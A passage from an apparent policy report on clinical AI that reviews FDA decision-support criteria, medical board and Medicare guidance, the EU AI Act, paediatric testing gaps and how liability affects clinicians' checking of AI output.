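Clinicians and AI can also divide the work by case. Everett and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues in which a system for detecting cancer in lymph node images learned to focus on the images that pathologists find hard and to pass others to them. This could save a lot of time, but like withholding answers, it depends on the system identifying the cases it handles poorly. It may be least able to do so in children's medicine, where models have been trained on less data.

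A less drastic division of work keeps the decision with the clinician and has the AI look for problems in it. Researchers were already building programs to criticise physicians' plans in 1983. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) argues for tools that draw attention to overlooked evidence and competing explanations instead of imitating the doctor's decision. For the vomiting boy, such a tool might highlight the nurse's note and prompt the doctor to check how far the vomit travels. An irrelevant prompt would take perhaps a minute of the doctor's time. The tool would still have to read the chart, because a model given only the doctor's summary is likely to start from reflux too.

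## Legal and professional duties to test and supervise clinical AI

A hospital can choose to adopt any of these working methods, but device regulators, medical boards, public insurers and the courts determine what it must do. These bodies have paid some attention to clinicians who trust software too much, but very little to benchmark scores.

### When decision support counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, that version replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced guidance from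 2022.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the document. To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It is not intended to analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It is intended to display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional. FDA adds that it must not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
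4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

When a doctor types a question about the vomiting three-week-old, that use of the software meets the first two criteria. If the software also analysed the baby's ultrasound scan, that function would be a device. Software intended to advise the baby's father would also be a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. However, FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for some patient software.

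The third criterion is hard to apply to a chatbot. The FDA accepts software that lists options, but software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails. The agency says it will not enforce the rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. That policy works for a program whose possible outputs the developer can list in advance, but a chatbot may offer five diagnoses in reply to one question and only one in reply to the next. In the boy's case, "reflux" was not the only reasonable answer, but the developer could hardly have known that before the doctor asked.

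The FDA bases its reading of the fourth criterion on automation bias. It describes the same errors of commission and omission that the boy's doctor made, and notes that the bias increases when a decision is urgent and the user has no time to consider other information. It therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, however well the software explains its output. One example is a program that detects sepsis from the patient's record and raises an alarm.

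Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that FDA has not settled which decisions are time-critical. The boy's case shows why this is difficult, since his doctor thought he was a well baby with reflux and had no reason to regard her question as urgent. Oddly, a background tool that detected "forceful vomits" in the nurse's note and warned of a dangerous blockage might need FDA review, while the chatbot that told the doctor it was reflux might not.

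### What clinicians should be able to see

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they built and validated it. They should describe the data and the results of clinical studies so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their own patients. The output should also show when patient information is missing or unexpected.

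FDA's recommendations address both over-reliance and test performance, but developers may take another approach. An exam score alone does not seem to satisfy the request for clinical study results. FDA sets no minimum accuracy for exempt software and does not review it before sale.

The criterion also concerns what the developer intends, and clinicians may behave differently. They may seldom check the output even when the product gives them everything they need to do so. Checking may not help much either, as Jabbour's trial of explanations from a biased model suggests.

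General chatbots fit poorly into this scheme. A company can say that its general assistant is not intended for diagnosis, even if thousands of doctors use it that way. A product marketed to clinicians, such as ChatGPT for Clinicians, is easier to classify because its maker has declared a medical use. But a language model's developer would struggle to describe the training data well enough for a doctor to judge whether they represent her patients. In one of FDA's examples, software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because its developer withholds such details. Applied strictly, the same reasoning could classify many LLM products as devices. Covington describes the guidance as silent on AI, and the guidance's few mentions of AI techniques do not settle the question.

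The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA wants oversight of generative AI to depend on risk. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk.

### Medical boards and Medicare

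The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. In April 2024 it published a policy, quoted by Ashoo, under which the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. The federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex model reached its answer, but says they must still interpret the answer and justify what they do with it. The policy is advice to the boards, which have no authority over software developers.

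FDA assumes that a doctor providing urgent care probably can't review the basis for a software recommendation, so it regulates the software, but the federation holds the doctor responsible whether or not the care is urgent.

Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, has more detailed guidance on the use of AI in its annual wellness visit. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, updated this guidance on 25 November 2026. According to Seugling, the update allows AI to administer the health risk assessment and a depression screen, collect histories from the record, reconcile medication lists and draft the prevention plan. The clinician must review each of these and still conduct the visit. CMS does not currently accept AI for the cognitive assessment or for routine measurements such as weight and blood pressure.

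The division makes sense for assessing cognition. CMS's *Annual Wellness Visit* tells clinicians to do this by direct observation or from reports by the patient, family and others, and a clinician who has talked with the patient is well placed to do so. Review is a weaker safeguard for the medication list because omissions are hard to notice. To find a missing drug, the clinician would have to compare the list with the record or ask the patient, which is most of the work of making the list.

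### The European Union, the WHO and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

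Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Developers must declare that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act does not set a minimum score or require the test to resemble clinical care, so a developer might try to rely on an exam-style benchmark.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law. This covers most software sold to inform diagnosis or treatment, because the EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A hospital that repurposes a general chatbot for such decisions may take on the developer's duties.

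The EU's high-risk AI duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed removing medical devices from the list of products to which these duties apply directly.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the clearest legal recognition of over-reliance, but knowing about a bias doesn't ensure that people resist it. Planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi's study despite their training. A developer could probably comply by providing a warning and a training module, without measuring how often users accept wrong answers.

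In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on large multimodal models, which include LLMs that also handle images. The guidance warns of automation bias and recommends that governments require independent audits after a model is released on a large scale, with published results broken down by type of user, for example by age. It is not binding on governments or developers.

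In Britain, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, also looks at intended purpose. Since 2023 it has held that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is. In England, two NHS safety standards also apply to health software. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to record possible hazards and show how they control them, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that use the software. Both standards are broad enough to cover over-reliance, but the people writing the hazard log have to think of including it.

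| Rule | Force | Over-reliance | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, January 2026 | Advice on a binding law | Clinicians must be able to review the basis for recommendations | Developers should describe validation; no minimum score |
| State medical boards' federation, April 2024 | Advice to boards | Physician accountable for harm | No duty on developers |
| Medicare wellness visits, November 2026 | Guidance on a paid service | Clinician reviews AI's work | No reported accuracy standard |
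| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Binding on AI devices from August 2028 | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared by developer |
| WHO guidance, January 2024 | Advice | Warns of automation bias | Independent audits after release |
| NHS safety standards | Binding in England | Only if identified as a hazard | Evidence that known risks are under control |

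### Requirements for children

American law is much stricter about paediatric testing for drugs than for devices. A 2003 law allows the FDA to require paediatric studies of many new drugs. A 2007 law requires companies seeking full premarket approval for a device to describe the children who have the condition it is intended for, if that information is readily available. They do not have to test the device on those children. The 2007 requirement does not apply to most AI devices, because they reach the market by an easier route in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

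Exempt decision support has even fewer safeguards. FDA recommends that developers name the intended patient population and describe the data so that clinicians can see whether the data are representative. Its examples include sex, ethnicity, disease and collection site, but not age, though "relevant sub-groups" could include infants. A developer who reported one accuracy figure for "children" would still give a neonatal unit little information about accuracy in newborns.

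Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to consider, when managing risks, whether a system is likely to harm people under 18. It does not require them to publish results by age group. The WHO's proposed audits come closer to what a paediatrician needs, but they are voluntary.

A label that excludes children would have limited effect on a general chatbot, because the emergency doctor in the invented case would use the same text box whether the patient was three weeks or 70 years old. Software could prompt for the patient's age and weight before answering, or decline questions about infants until someone has tested it on infant cases. Neither the American nor the European rules specifically require these safeguards.

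### The case for a responsible clinician

Most of these rules assume that patients are safe enough if a named clinician reviews the AI's output and answers for the result. This arrangement is useful because a clinician can examine the patient, learn what the record leaves out, and reject advice that would be right for someone else. Patients also know whom to complain to, and medical boards and malpractice insurers already know how to deal with clinicians. Someone who may have to defend a decision also has a reason to check it carefully.

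That last argument works only if the doctor can find the error when she reviews the answer. Junior clinicians missed most of GPT-4o's hallucinations in simulated encounters, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. A senior doctor may do better, but the threat of blame doesn't give her more time or help her see what the model missed. Bettelheim reports an example from the AMA in which a plausible recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to check it. Triage is harder still, because a system can get the severity of a patient's illness wrong before the attending doctor knows the patient exists.

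Holding clinicians responsible is a useful safeguard but a poor substitute for testing the model. If a hospital chooses a tool that performs badly on newborns, accountable doctors will catch some of its errors and be blamed for the ones they miss.

### How liability affects checking

Legal responsibility can push doctors to agree with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. Mock juries considered two invented malpractice cases against radiologists, one who missed a brain bleed and one who missed a lung cancer in a patient who died. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had also missed the problem.

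In both scenarios, the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, and the jurors knew the outcome. The scenarios don't show how a jury would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice. But a radiologist who has read about the result may decide that overruling the AI is the riskier choice. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. Fear of a lawsuit would lead doctors to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, which by the break-even formula helps patients only if the model is good enough.

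Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate, so accurate test results are in doctors' own interest. If jurors know that a tool raises many false alarms, as the kidney model in Toronto did, they can see why a competent doctor might dismiss one. An inflated accuracy figure would make dismissing an alarm look reckless.

Developers can defend themselves by arguing that the clinician is responsible. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. OpenAI's terms for its clinician product also make users responsible for every care decision. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

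### Moving duties to developers and hospitals

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It also wants hospitals, insurers or vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be liable for harm caused by its errors. A framework the AMA published in October also targets indemnification clauses, which can pass a vendor's legal costs to its customer, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

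The AMA's underlying principle is sound, although the group represents doctors and so has an interest in making others pay. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) summarises the principle as placing accountability on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. A developer can find out how often its model fails on newborns, and a hospital can test the model on local records or in a silent trial. An individual doctor can do neither, but she can still physically examine the patient.

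The phrase "as intended" could leave a doctor unprotected in the cases where she most needs protection. If a developer tells users to verify every answer, a doctor who accepts one without checking has arguably not used the product as intended. A broader shield that removed all liability would give her less reason to check. One compromise would protect her if she made the checks that the hospital's policy requires, and hold the hospital responsible for whether that policy was realistic.

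Hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, because outsiders find it hard to spot faults in an opaque system. But developers can't see what happened to patients unless hospitals report it. Each needs the other's data, which is an argument for giving both a duty to share it.

The European Union is already moving some liability to producers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It may still be hard to show that a wrong answer is a defect when the model is known to make mistakes.

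### AI that acts without a sign-off

These duties assume that a clinician reviews the AI's output before it affects a patient. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing AI that renews prescriptions. Under the plan announced in January 2026, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a Newsweek conference that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance and that Utah is considering shared liability. Anderson said that in most states the health care provider is still liable.

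Renewals are a cautious place to begin, since a clinician has already chosen the drug. The main danger is a change in the patient's health that never reaches the AI, such as a new pregnancy or failing kidneys. If the reviewers found no serious mistake in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. It could also be close to zero. Because 250 reviews are too few to tell, monitoring has to continue after the reviews stop.

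Clinicians cannot over-rely on an AI system whose decisions they never see. The safety of such a system depends much more on the accuracy test. If the test score is inflated, the system's unexpected errors would reach patients without a clinician reviewing them first.

Federal policy is moving in the same direction. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that CMS published a roadmap in November 2026 that would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy where evidence supports it. The roadmap proposes a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness, and weighs AI's risks against the delays and avoidable errors of existing care. This is fairer than requiring perfection, but "today" needs a definition. In the earlier illustrative example, unaided clinicians were right in 78% of cases, the AI alone in 90%, and clinicians using the AI in 91.2%.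 The AI alone would easily meet the standard if "today" means unaided clinicians, but would fail if it means clinicians using the AI.

The roadmap also proposes paying for outcomes in areas such as chronic disease management and prevention. This would reward tools that make people healthier, whatever their benchmark scores. It could also encourage cutting clinician review to save money, unless the payment rules require it or it demonstrably improves outcomes. CMS also wants to test new payment arrangements with states in Medicaid, the public programme that covers a large share of American children, so the question of what counts as "better than today" for a newborn may come up before anyone has the data to answer it.

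The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician and says in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI is not eligible. The AMA has also published a governance framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that industry groups are writing such guidance because there is no federal regulation. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control these agents and answer for their mistakes.
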